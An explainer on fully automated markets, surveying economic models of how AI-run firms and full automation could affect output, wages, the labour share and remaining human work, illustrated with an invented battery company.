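# Fully automated markets: competing AI firms and the displacement of human labour

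## What is a fully automated market?

A fully automated market is a hypothetical market in which competing firms run by artificial intelligence (AI) produce, buy and sell without human labour. Full automation means that machines can do every task in production, including management, at a cost firms will pay. A robot that can lay bricks, but at ten times a bricklayer's wage, would not replace bricklayers. Many writers connect full automation with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all economically valuable work. Even with AGI, a factory would need robots, electricity and land before it could run without people.

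No fully automated market exists. In *Economics in the Age of AI*, a June 2026 column, Ikeuchi treats a "fully automated society" as a thought experiment and says it is not a forecast for the near future. Automation today is partial, with machines doing some tasks and people doing the rest, and all current job data describe this situation. Reasoning that holds for partial automation can fail for full automation. For example, a welder who loses work to a robot can retrain as an inspector only if inspection still needs a person.

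### From single tasks to ownership

Tarn Batteries is an invented company that employs 400 people and makes battery packs for electric bicycles and warehouse robots. The table shows how Tarn changes as machines take over more of it, assuming other firms automate at about the same pace.

| What machines have taken over | Who works | Who decides | Who owns | Who buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks | 400 people, alongside machines | Managers | Shareholders | Cyclists and warehouse firms |
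| Whole jobs | About 40 people, mostly managers and engineers | Managers | Shareholders | The same customers, less whatever 360 former employees have stopped spending |
| Management | Machines, with a few human overseers | Software, within limits that the board sets | Shareholders | The same customers, though software does the ordering for the warehouse firms |
| Investment | Machines | Software, on new plants and dividends too | Shareholders, who receive what the software pays out | Mostly other firms; people buy out of dividends, savings or state payments |
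| Ownership | Machines | Software | Nobody whom a court or tax office can identify | Whoever can pay; no dividend from Tarn reaches a person |

A job consists of several tasks. Tarn's inspector checks cells, logs faults, argues with suppliers and trains newcomers. If a camera takes over checking the cells, the inspector can stay employed and spend more time dealing with suppliers. The job disappears only when machines can also do the remaining tasks, or when too few remain to justify a salary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a scenario in which no company ever plans to automate fully, but each looks for savings one department at a time.

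Automating management is different from automating tasks. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) separates firms that use AI tools from firms that delegate economic decisions to software. By that distinction, if Tarn had a thousand AI tools but its purchasing manager still approved every order, it would have automated tasks but not management. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) explains that owners hire managers to use discretion, because a buyer ordered to purchase raw materials at a set price misses the bargain when the market falls. That discretion loses its value where a machine can continuously compute the right decision. Fagan adds that no corporation today has eliminated managerial discretion, because some changes cannot be foreseen. If one did, its remaining human manager would look more like a trustee, who guards property, than a director, who exercises business judgement.

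The pressure to automate fully comes from speed. In the *AI Risk Spectrum* scenario, human sales teams need hours or days to prepare a quote that automated suppliers can negotiate immediately. Human managers who try to check the software's orders fall behind because hundreds more go out while they review the first batch, and shareholders revolt when returns lag behind those of fully automated competitors. The scenario is fictional, but it shows that the stages need not arrive in order, since its automated managers still hire people through gig platforms to carry boxes and send instructions to their phones.

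Whether to build another plant is a bigger decision than how to run an existing one. Software that sets Tarn's prices works with the capital the owners have provided, whereas software that invests determines how much capital Tarn will have next year. If it spends $10 million on a second production line instead of paying a dividend, the shareholders own a larger company but have no more money to spend.

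In the extreme case, a business has no owner. Fagan's example is a newsletter that gathers articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and collects payment through automated contracts. It would keep running even if the record of its owner disappeared. He also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's point that AI agents can create other agents that nobody asked for and perhaps nobody owns. An ownerless business could escape tax and so undercut taxed rivals. Fagan proposes applying an old rule of property law, under which whoever first takes control of an untraceable system becomes its owner. He would add bounties for systems worth too little to attract anyone. The owner of a battery plant would be easier to trace, since the plant stands on land with a registered title.

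### The economic terms

Economists usually model automation using task-based production, in which a firm gives each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. For example, if testing a battery pack costs $2 with a person and 50 cents with a camera, the firm uses the camera. Capital includes buildings, machines and compute, the processing capacity on which AI systems run.

Tarn's gain from the camera depends on its rivals. Under perfect competition, many firms sell the same product, newcomers enter freely and nobody can set the price, so a pack that costs $80 to make, including an ordinary return on capital, cannot sell for $90 for long. Profit is what a firm keeps after paying its costs, and the extra profit from a new machine tends to be brief. David Ricardo explained two centuries ago, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, that the first user of a machine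 makes great profits for a time, but then others adopt it, the price falls to the cost of production, and the gain passes to buyers. Rent, which is income from owning something scarce that competition cannot quickly reproduce, lasts longer. For example, rivals can copy Tarn's factory in a couple of years, but not the lithium deposit beside it.

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for human work; if wages make up $60 of every $100 of income, it is 60%. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, the American labour share has declined 10% since the early 2000s. Who receives income matters for sales because people differ in their propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar that they spend. A welder might spend $90 of an extra $100 and a rich shareholder $40. Moving $100 from the welder to the shareholder would then reduce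 spending by $50, unless somebody borrows the shareholder's savings and spends them on investment.

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision has for people who had no part in it, such as fumes drifting from Tarn's coating line into a neighbour's garden. Layoffs can have a similar effect by reducing spending. When Tarn dismisses a welder, the café where she had lunch loses a customer. Economists call the sales that other firms lose because of one firm's layoffs a demand externality.

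Partial equilibrium analysis studies one market and holds the rest fixed. In the market for packs, prices fall, cyclists buy more, and Tarn may even hire. General equilibrium analysis lets all markets adjust together. Dismissed welders compete for work in other trades, wages there change, and cyclists spend what they saved on packs on other things. Many disputes about automation come from applying a conclusion about one market to the whole economy. Tarn can halve its wage bill with little effect on its own sales, but if every employer did the same, the lost wages would be too large to leave out of the analysis.

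### Displacement, unemployment and low pay

Displacement is the loss of a task or job to a machine, whether or not the worker then finds other work. Unemployment is being without a job and looking for one. A displaced worker may therefore not be unemployed, though people often treat the two as the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) covers Americans aged 20 and over who had held a job for at least three years and lost or left it because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. It counts these workers whether or not machines were the cause. Most were back in work, and 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force, so neither group counted as unemployed.

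Falling pay is a separate outcome, and it can affect workers whom no machine has displaced. Suppose a town has 100 welders, all employed at $30 an hour. Robots then become available that do an hour of ordinary welding for $14. At the old wage, employers now want only 40 welders, for awkward corners that the robots cannot reach. If a union contract or a minimum wage holds pay at $30, the other 60 are unemployed. If pay can fall, the 60 offer to do both kinds of work for less. Once the wage reaches $14, a welder costs no more than a robot, and employers will take on all 100 again. Every welder then earns less than half as much as before, including the 40 whose tasks the robots cannot do.

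Because wages are flexible, welders face lower pay rather than unemployment. Some may refuse $14 and stop looking for work, but statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking. The unemployment rate could therefore stay steady while earnings collapse. The chance of a better wage in another trade keeps employers from pushing welders' pay down to the robot's cost, but this protection weakens as more trades get robots.

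### Two centuries of the argument

Ricardo had long believed that labour-saving machinery benefited everyone, but in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his book in 1821, he argued that it could harm workers. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce £15,000 of food and necessaries, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 for the next year's wages instead of £13,000. His profit is unchanged, but he can no longer employ most of his workers. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted this as one of only two cases in which machinery could lower the general rate of wages;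 the other was a machine that consumes more of the workers' goods than it produces. Ricardo still did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that inventions were introduced gradually, that savings from higher net income would eventually restore the demand for labour, and that a country that held machines back would drive its capital abroad.

John Maynard Keynes gave technological unemployment its modern name in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), defining it as unemployment that arises when people find ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in progressive countries to rise between four and eight times in a century, with a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes the failure of the short week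 to arrive to the well-off, who took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. New uses for labour did appear, and they are central to the theory in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In this theory, automation has a displacement effect, which moves tasks from people to machines, and new tasks have a reinstatement effect, which raises the demand for labour and the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks offset lost ones for decades, but that over the thirty years before they wrote, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

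### What changes when no task needs a person

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940, such as airplane designer and solar photovoltaic electrician. The researchers identified new titles by comparing successive editions of the index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify jobs. Because the Bureau does not count workers by detailed title, they assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held them. A later paper by the same team, summarised by the MIT Stone Center, used the occupations that individual people wrote down, and found that 18% of workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. The two figures are compatible because their starting dates differ, but the smaller one is based on more reliable counts.

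Autor and colleagues matched patents to occupations and found that inventions which improve or extend what an occupation produces led to new job titles and more employment, while inventions that do the workers' tasks for them reduced employment and produced no new titles. New work has therefore depended on growing demand and on inventions other than automation, in both cases for things that people were still needed to make.

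Under full automation, new tasks no longer create a need for human labour, because machines can by definition do those too. Ricardo considered a farmer who replaces men with horses, and noted that the men might still find work in manufactures or as servants. Horses could not do those jobs, but a sufficiently general machine could. He also held that capital which stays in a country must employ somebody, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". That remains true under any degree of partial automation but is false under full automation, when no firm needs human work. The question is then whether anyone would still pay for it, and how much.

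Ikeuchi asks how people would get the means to buy anything once they can no longer rely on wages, and considers a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a possible answer. He expects land, good locations, energy and rare metals to stay scarce, which raises the question of who would collect the rent on them. He also thinks that even if everyone had an income, a gap in power could remain between those who control the machines and those who only have access to them.

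Partial automation raises milder versions of those problems, but two further questions arise mainly under full automation. One is whether firms could keep growing with hardly any human customers, as in the writer Scott Alexander's "ascended economy". The other is whether people could still steer a "production web", Andrew Critch's name for a network of automated companies that trade among themselves and need nothing from outside. Tarn's shareholders, for example, would need to know whether the company could survive against rivals that reinvested if they told its software to stop expanding and pay out everything it earned.

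## What happens to output and wages when machines can do all the work?

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of capital and labour into an amount of output. A simple one is Y = √(K × L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Suppose the number of workers is fixed at 100. With 100 units of capital, output is 100. Another 100 units of capital add 41 to output, and 100 more add only 32, because the same workers have to run all the machines. Economists call this diminishing returns.

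Machines also wear out. Suppose 5% of capital wears out each year, while people save 25% of output and invest it in new machines. With 100 units of capital, the economy adds 25 units a year and loses 5, so it grows quickly. With 2,500 units, output is 500, so the economy adds 125 units a year and loses 125, and growth stops. If people saved 50% instead, output would eventually reach 1,000, but growth would stop there too. Sustained growth therefore needs technology that keeps making each worker more productive. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), such technology has improved by about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

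### When machines replace workers

Suppose a machine can do anything a worker can. Trammell and Korinek begin with the formula Y = AK + BL, where a unit of capital produces A a year and a worker produces B. Machines no longer need workers to run them, so doubling the machines doubles their output. Since machines can build machines, A is also the number of new machines one machine can build in a year.

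Once people produce only a small part of output, the formula is close to Y = AK. If people save a share s of output, they add sAK of capital each year. If a share δ of capital wears out, they lose δK. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate:

growth = sA − δ

With A = 0.4 and 5% depreciation, a saving rate of 25% gives growth of 10% − 5% = 5% a year, and output doubles in 14 years. A saving rate of 50% gives 20% − 5% = 15%, and output doubles in five years. Higher saving raises growth permanently here, whereas in the economy with a fixed workforce it raised output but growth still stopped. If A improves, growth accelerates. Doubling A to 0.8 would lift growth from 5% to 15% at the 25% saving rate.

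The labour share falls toward zero, but wages need not fall. Suppose workers produce and earn 60 units of output and machines produce 40, so the labour share is 60%. With ten times as many machines, machine output rises to 400 units and the labour share falls to 13%. With a hundred times as many, the labour share falls to 1.5%. Workers still produce and earn 60 units in both cases.

Trammell and Korinek find that wages could also rise or fall. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise with output, since the growing stock of machines still makes workers slightly more productive. Wages can fall if capital moves away from workers. Suppose owners can buy tools for workers or robots that work alone. When robots improve, owners move money from tools to robots until both earn the same return. Workers then have fewer tools, so they produce and earn less, even though total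 output rises.

Land and minerals can also limit output, because machines cannot make more of them. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land receives 5% of income. Full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, and each 1% of general productivity growth then supports output growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%. Without productivity growth, the economy eventually stops growing. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind soon, since natural resources receive less than 5% of income and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it. However, a low share today does not settle the question, because land's share would rise as machines multiplied if they could not substitute for land.

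All these calculations assume that everything produced finds a buyer, whether a household or a firm that is expanding.

### Hanson's early model

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which the economist Robin Hanson announced in September 1998, presents an early formal model of an economy where machines can do all the work. Output in the model depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital. Intelligent machines can also supply labour, but at first they cost too much to build. Meanwhile, ordinary computers make people more productive, so wages rise with output.

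Once computers are cheap enough, firms build intelligent machines until the last one earns only enough to cover its cost. A person who does the same work can earn no more than the machine, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. If prices halve every two years, a wage of $30 an hour falls to $15 after two years and to less than $1 after ten.

Using numbers he considers conservative, Hanson calculates that the world economy's growth would rise from 4.3% a year, which doubles output in 16 years, to 45%, which doubles it in 18 months. The result depends heavily on whether people still do some jobs. If customers' insistence on human service keeps labour's weight in production at 5% instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months and wages rise with it.

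The model leaves out wear on machines and lets firms build them instantly, both of which speed up growth, but it mostly assumes that faster growth does not speed up invention. Hanson also cited his own projection of past trends, which gave a median date of about 2025, with large uncertainty, for world output to start doubling every one to two years, but that acceleration did not happen.

### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

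Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what work and pay would look like long after AGI arrives. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. His two main assumptions are that every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of compute, which for physical work includes the energy to run machines, and that compute keeps growing without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and owners of compute are paid, for each unit they supply, what the last unit adds to output.

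Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output cannot keep expanding unless bottleneck work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. He suggests that this work may include producing energy, growing food and delivering goods. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. It may include hospitality, crafts and live performance.

His argument then goes as follows:

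1. **Machines take over all bottleneck work.** Suppose only people could deliver goods. As factories produced more, each delivery would become more valuable, until it was worth using compute for deliveries despite the cost. People may still do some deliveries alongside the machines.
2. **Output becomes linear in compute and labour.** Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply each other's value. After AGI, they add up, because a worker simply saves the compute that would otherwise do the job. If all work is bottleneck work, output is Y = A(Q + H), where Q is the stock of compute, H is the amount of compute needed to replace all workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute.
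3. **Output grows as fast as compute.** Nothing else has to improve. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute, but it does not become infinite in finite time.
4. **Wages tend to the cost of replacement compute.** If a unit of compute produces $2 an hour and replacing a welder takes 18 units, the welder earns $36. People in supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than their replacement cost, since otherwise firms would automate the work.
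5. **The labour share tends to zero.** Compute keeps growing, while the amount needed to replace all workers does not.

Wages keep falling in Hanson's model because computers work with other inputs and have diminishing returns, so each computer adds less output as computers become cheap and plentiful. In Restrepo's model, wages settle at a positive level because no input besides compute is scarce, so an extra unit of compute always adds the same output.

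Restrepo uses estimates of computing power to illustrate how small the labour share could become. A human brain may perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and all the world's computers together about 10²¹. In the long run, computers might reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would perform at most about 10²⁸, so the labour share would be about one part in 10²⁶. The estimate of 10⁵⁴ is highly speculative, but the share tends to zero whenever compute grows without limit. By the same estimates, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match everyone alive.

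### How average wages can rise while the labour share vanishes

Suppose 100 workers each produce and earn $30 an hour in an economy without compute, so the labour share is 100%. After AGI, replacing one worker takes 18 units of compute, each worth $2 an hour, so each worker earns $36 an hour. If the economy has 178,200 units of compute, total output is $360,000 an hour, of which workers receive $3,600. The average wage has risen by 20%, but the labour share has fallen to 1%.

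Restrepo argues that the average wage cannot fall below its level before AGI. Suppose it was $30 an hour before AGI and fell to $25 after. Ten typical workers could move to a "no-AGI zone" and work as they did before, producing $30 an hour each. The rest of the economy would lose $250 an hour and the zone would produce $300, so total output would rise. But competitive markets already maximize total output, so this gain is impossible, and the average wage must be at least $30.

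The argument holds only for workers on average, so some can lose heavily while others gain more. It also fails if production needs land or other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages and these resources would still rise, but this would not help a worker who owns no land.

How wages change during the transition to full automation depends on what holds it back. If compute is scarce, firms automate the tasks that need the least compute first. Workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise continuously. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as a breakthrough makes it possible. When machines take over the last task that a group of workers can do, that group's wages drop suddenly.

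### Objections to Restrepo's model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question Restrepo's definition of AGI. They doubt that compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. However, they add that machines do not need to do everything for the economy to grow, and that a set of tasks whose expansion lets output grow without limit is enough. This weaker requirement makes Restrepo's growth result easier to reach.

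Their doubts about scarce resources are more damaging, because rare minerals could limit growth even if machines did all the work. Restrepo's formula also holds spending patterns fixed as people get richer, but evidence shows that richer people shift their spending toward things like healthcare, education and entertainment.

Thompson and colleagues also dispute that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could end up better off than they would be without automation and still be worse off than they are now. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks, and they warn that owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they add to output.

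Finally, Restrepo assumes that compute will grow. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in the performance per dollar of microprocessors slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. These figures are old and do not cover the graphics chips used for AI, which kept improving for longer. However, they expect those chips to meet the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

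A machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks computer vision can already do, even if automation costs halved every year. But Trammell and Korinek argue that if technology keeps raising wages, a machine that can do all work at some fixed cost eventually becomes cheaper than a person, even if the machine never improves. In that case, high costs would delay full automation but not prevent it.

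### When a few tasks still need people

An economy in which machines do almost everything can be very different from one in which they do everything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that output depends on all of them and plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. If a battery pack needs $50 of assembly by machines and $10 of inspection by a person, and the cost of assembly falls to $1, inspection rises from 17% of the total cost to 91%, although the inspector does nothing new. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that activities whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a rising share of the economy.

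In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the share of automated tasks approaches 100% without reaching it. Growth stays steady, and labour still receives about two thirds of income because people do the tasks that limit output. If machines took over every task, output would equal the level of technology multiplied by the capital stock (an "AK" model), and growth would accelerate as technology improved.

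Labour keeps its share only if automation is slow enough. Aghion and colleagues note that if firms automate the remaining tasks too fast relative to investment, nearly all income can go to capital. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out how fast is too fast. They rank tasks by complexity, which they measure by the compute a machine needs to do them. Progress in AI steadily raises the complexity that machines can handle. The result depends on how human tasks are distributed along this scale:

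- **No upper limit.** There are always some tasks too complex for machines. Wages can rise forever if enough of these tasks remain, but they collapse if the remaining tasks run out too quickly.
- **An upper limit.** The human brain has finite computing power, so machines eventually reach the most complex task that people can do. Wages then collapse however much people save.

Wages can collapse before machines do everything. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines do 91%. At that point, workers are so plentiful in the remaining tasks that some go back to competing with machines, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

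More capital can prevent the collapse, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable as machines multiply. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the values they use in their simulations, and no upper limit on complexity, their formulas give these long-run results:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
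| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None; wages collapse to the return on capital |

Faster automation therefore helps workers up to a point and then hurts them. At an automation rate of 15%, wages grow by 6% a year but output grows by 18%, so the labour share shrinks.

Korinek and Suh also simulate the path to AGI over 20 years and over five, based on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

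When the model includes scarce minerals that receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if firms automate only 1% of the remaining tasks a year, because the scarcity holds back the growth of capital. In a separate version where AI also automates research, technology can improve so quickly that wages recover after the collapse and keep rising. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model.

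A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation. In a simulation based on the 20-year scenario, it would start in year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all the output it could have produced.

Restrepo claims that average wages rise, while Korinek and Suh find that they collapse, because the two use different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after full automation are the same as in an economy with no automation, which is consistent with Restrepo's result. But their simulations start with machines already doing 61% of tasks, and wages then fall by almost two thirds. This supports Thompson and colleagues' objection that workers could be no worse off than if automation had never begun, but much worse off than today.

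### The models compared

| Model | Key assumption | Growth | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workforce | Machines need workers to run them | Stops unless technology improves | Rise with productivity | Roughly constant |
| Basic full automation (Trammell and Korinek) | Machines can replace workers in everything | sA − δ, and faster if A rises | Constant in the simplest case; can rise or fall in others | Tends to zero |
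| Hanson | Computers keep getting cheaper and can do human work | Rises from 4.3% to 45% a year | Rise at first, then fall with computer prices | Tends to zero, unless some jobs stay human |
| Aghion and colleagues, almost full automation | Every task is essential and a few always need people | Steady | Rise with output | About two thirds |
| Korinek and Suh, no limit on task complexity | Some tasks always remain too complex for machines | About 2% a year with slow automation | Rise if automation is slow enough; otherwise collapse | Stays positive with slow automation; tends to zero with fast automation |
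| Korinek and Suh, limited task complexity | Machines eventually do every task | 18% a year after full automation | Rise, then collapse | Tends to zero |
| Restrepo | Compute can do all work and grows without limit | Same as compute, or faster if AI does research | Tend to at most the cost of replacement compute; average at least as high as with no automation | Tends to zero |

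## What paid work could remain for people?

People might still find paid work even if machines could do every job better. Machines could be fully occupied with more valuable tasks, or buyers could prefer to deal with a person.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may someday be better than people at everything, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than another producer would. In one of his examples, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because he would have an hour less to make deals for every hour he spent typing.

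Suppose Tarn Batteries has 20 servers, must inspect 100 packs an hour, and can hire up to 50 people. Servers and people can each do two kinds of work:

| | Engineering | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| One server | Worth $200 an hour | 10 packs an hour |
| One person | Worth 50 cents an hour | 1 pack an hour |

A server is 400 times better than a person at engineering and ten times better at inspection. Without people, Tarn needs ten servers for inspection, and the other ten do engineering worth $2,000 an hour. If 50 people inspect half the packs, five servers move to engineering, which is then worth $3,000 an hour. The 50 people add $1,000 an hour, or $20 each. Tarn gains by hiring them at any wage below $20, and if other employers have similar servers, competition for workers pushes the wage up toward $20. As in Restrepo's model, the wage is limited by the cost of the compute that would replace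 the worker.

People get this work because servers are scarce. If Tarn had enough servers for every inspection and every useful engineering project, a human inspector would add nothing. Smith argues that compute will always be limited, and that people will do the jobs that would otherwise take compute away from more valuable uses.

In the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith responds to the common objection that compute will become almost free. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society will pay more for AI's best uses, so taking a server away from those uses becomes more expensive however many servers there are.

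In the June 2026 podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel interviewed two economists who study what paid work could remain for people. Trammell described Moore's law as the value of computation halving every 18 months, because people run out of valuable uses for it that fast. Patel replied that this may no longer be true, since an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips now exist.

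### Why the wage can fall below the cost of food

Now suppose better software lets a server inspect 200 packs an hour instead of 10, and nothing else changes. Without people, half a server can inspect everything, and the rest do engineering worth $3,900 an hour. With 50 human inspectors, the engineering is worth $3,950. The 50 people now add only $50 an hour, or $1 each. Someone who works eight hours earns at most $8, which is too little to live on if a day's food costs $10.

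People still have a comparative advantage in inspection, because their engineering is worth only 50 cents an hour. But neither this advantage nor Tarn's higher output keeps the wage up.

For an hour of human work, Tarn will pay at most the value of a server's hour in its best use, divided by the number of human hours it replaces. This was $200 ÷ 10 = $20 at first, and is now $200 ÷ 200 = $1. For the wage to return to $20, an hour of server engineering would have to be worth $4,000. Smith expects that value to keep rising, but better AI also replaces more human hours, and comparative advantage does not determine whether the value or the number of hours replaced will rise faster. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly objects that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks while wages collapse and most of the gains go to capital.

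Smith claims only that well-paid work is possible. He also refers readers to Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages fall sharply when machines take over the last task.

Comparative advantage may not even guarantee a job. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a 2024 reply to Smith, objects that it relies on simplifying assumptions that strong AI would break. The Tarn example makes one such assumption, that people inspect as reliably as servers. If a person instead missed one more faulty pack than a server for every hundred inspected, and each miss cost Tarn $3,000 in repairs and compensation, then at one pack an hour the extra mistakes would cost $30 an hour on average. Tarn would not want the inspector even for free. Patel expects this kind of problem to grow as firms organise production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agrees that a single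 human step could slow production or lower the quality of the whole product.

### Barnett's subsistence argument

People and data centres both need land and energy, though people do not need compute. Smith concedes that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households sometimes run short. He thinks the supply of chips may be harder to expand than the supply of energy, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He still wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

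Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter issue from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that scarce inputs will probably win in the end. He uses this production function:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Here A is the level of technology, W is land, and K is physical capital such as factories and roads. L includes both people and the AI workers that can replace them. As in Restrepo's model, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and the wage starts at $30 an hour. If technology does not improve, the wage changes as follows:

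| What grows | What stays fixed | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, 100 times | Capital and land | $4.75 |
| Labour and capital, 100 times | Land | $19 |
| Labour and capital, a million times | Land | $7.50 |
| Labour, capital and land, 100 times | Nothing | $30 |

The first row describes Barnett's short-run worry, which is that software can multiply as fast as firms can build hardware for it, while a railway network takes far longer to double. The second and third rows describe his long-run worry, because even if capital grows as fast as labour, each worker has less land to work with.

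Better technology can offset both effects. In the second row, a 58% rise in productivity would bring the wage back to $30. Barnett thinks AI could speed up invention enough to keep wages high for many years, but that physical limits must eventually stop productivity growth. Growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

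When all workers were human, wages could fall only so far. If people could not afford food, some died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. AI workers remove this limit because they can keep working at any wage that covers their running costs. If an AI worker uses less energy than a person to do the same job, the wage can settle below what a person needs to survive.

Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. An economy could grow for centuries before reaching the limits of technology, so those limits do little to support these figures. The 20-year estimate depends more on whether AI workers multiply much faster than factories and roads. Barnett also says regulation, distrust of AI managers and a preference for human workers could keep wages up.

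In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the same problem in Restrepo's model. Benzell agrees that AI could use up resources that workers need, but he sees a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today. He doubts that AI could provide every service, citing a Jewish ceremony in which a family pays five silver coins to a member of the priestly line.

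Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse but living standards to rise, because people also have other sources of income, such as investments. A person with neither investments nor state support would still have a serious problem.

### Are people like horses?

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, whose role in farming shrank and then disappeared as tractors spread. Horses were replaced even though they had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that horses needed urban land for stables and people's time, and that motor vehicles made both the land and the time more valuable in other uses. Once a horse's work was worth less than its upkeep, its owner had no reason to keep it.

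*On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that horses survive today largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers. By analogy, some human jobs could survive but be too few for everyone who wants one.

The comparison with horses has limits. Horses owned no property and could not vote, whereas people can live on income from land or shares and can elect governments that tax AI or restrict its energy use. These differences protect people's living standards more than their wages. A more important difference for wages is that customers may care whether a person does the work, whereas they did not care whether a horse or an engine pulled a cart.

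### Work that buyers want a person to do

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, predicts in his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, spending will move to what he calls the relational sector. This sector consists of goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts.

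Imas's opening example is Starbucks. Coffee is easy to automate, and the company spent years replacing workers with machines and standard procedures. According to Imas, it then decided this was a mistake, cut back on automation and hired more baristas for each store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. The case is weak evidence for the whole economy, because ceramic cups and comfortable seats do not require a barista, and customers may have disliked understaffed cafés without objecting to machines in general.

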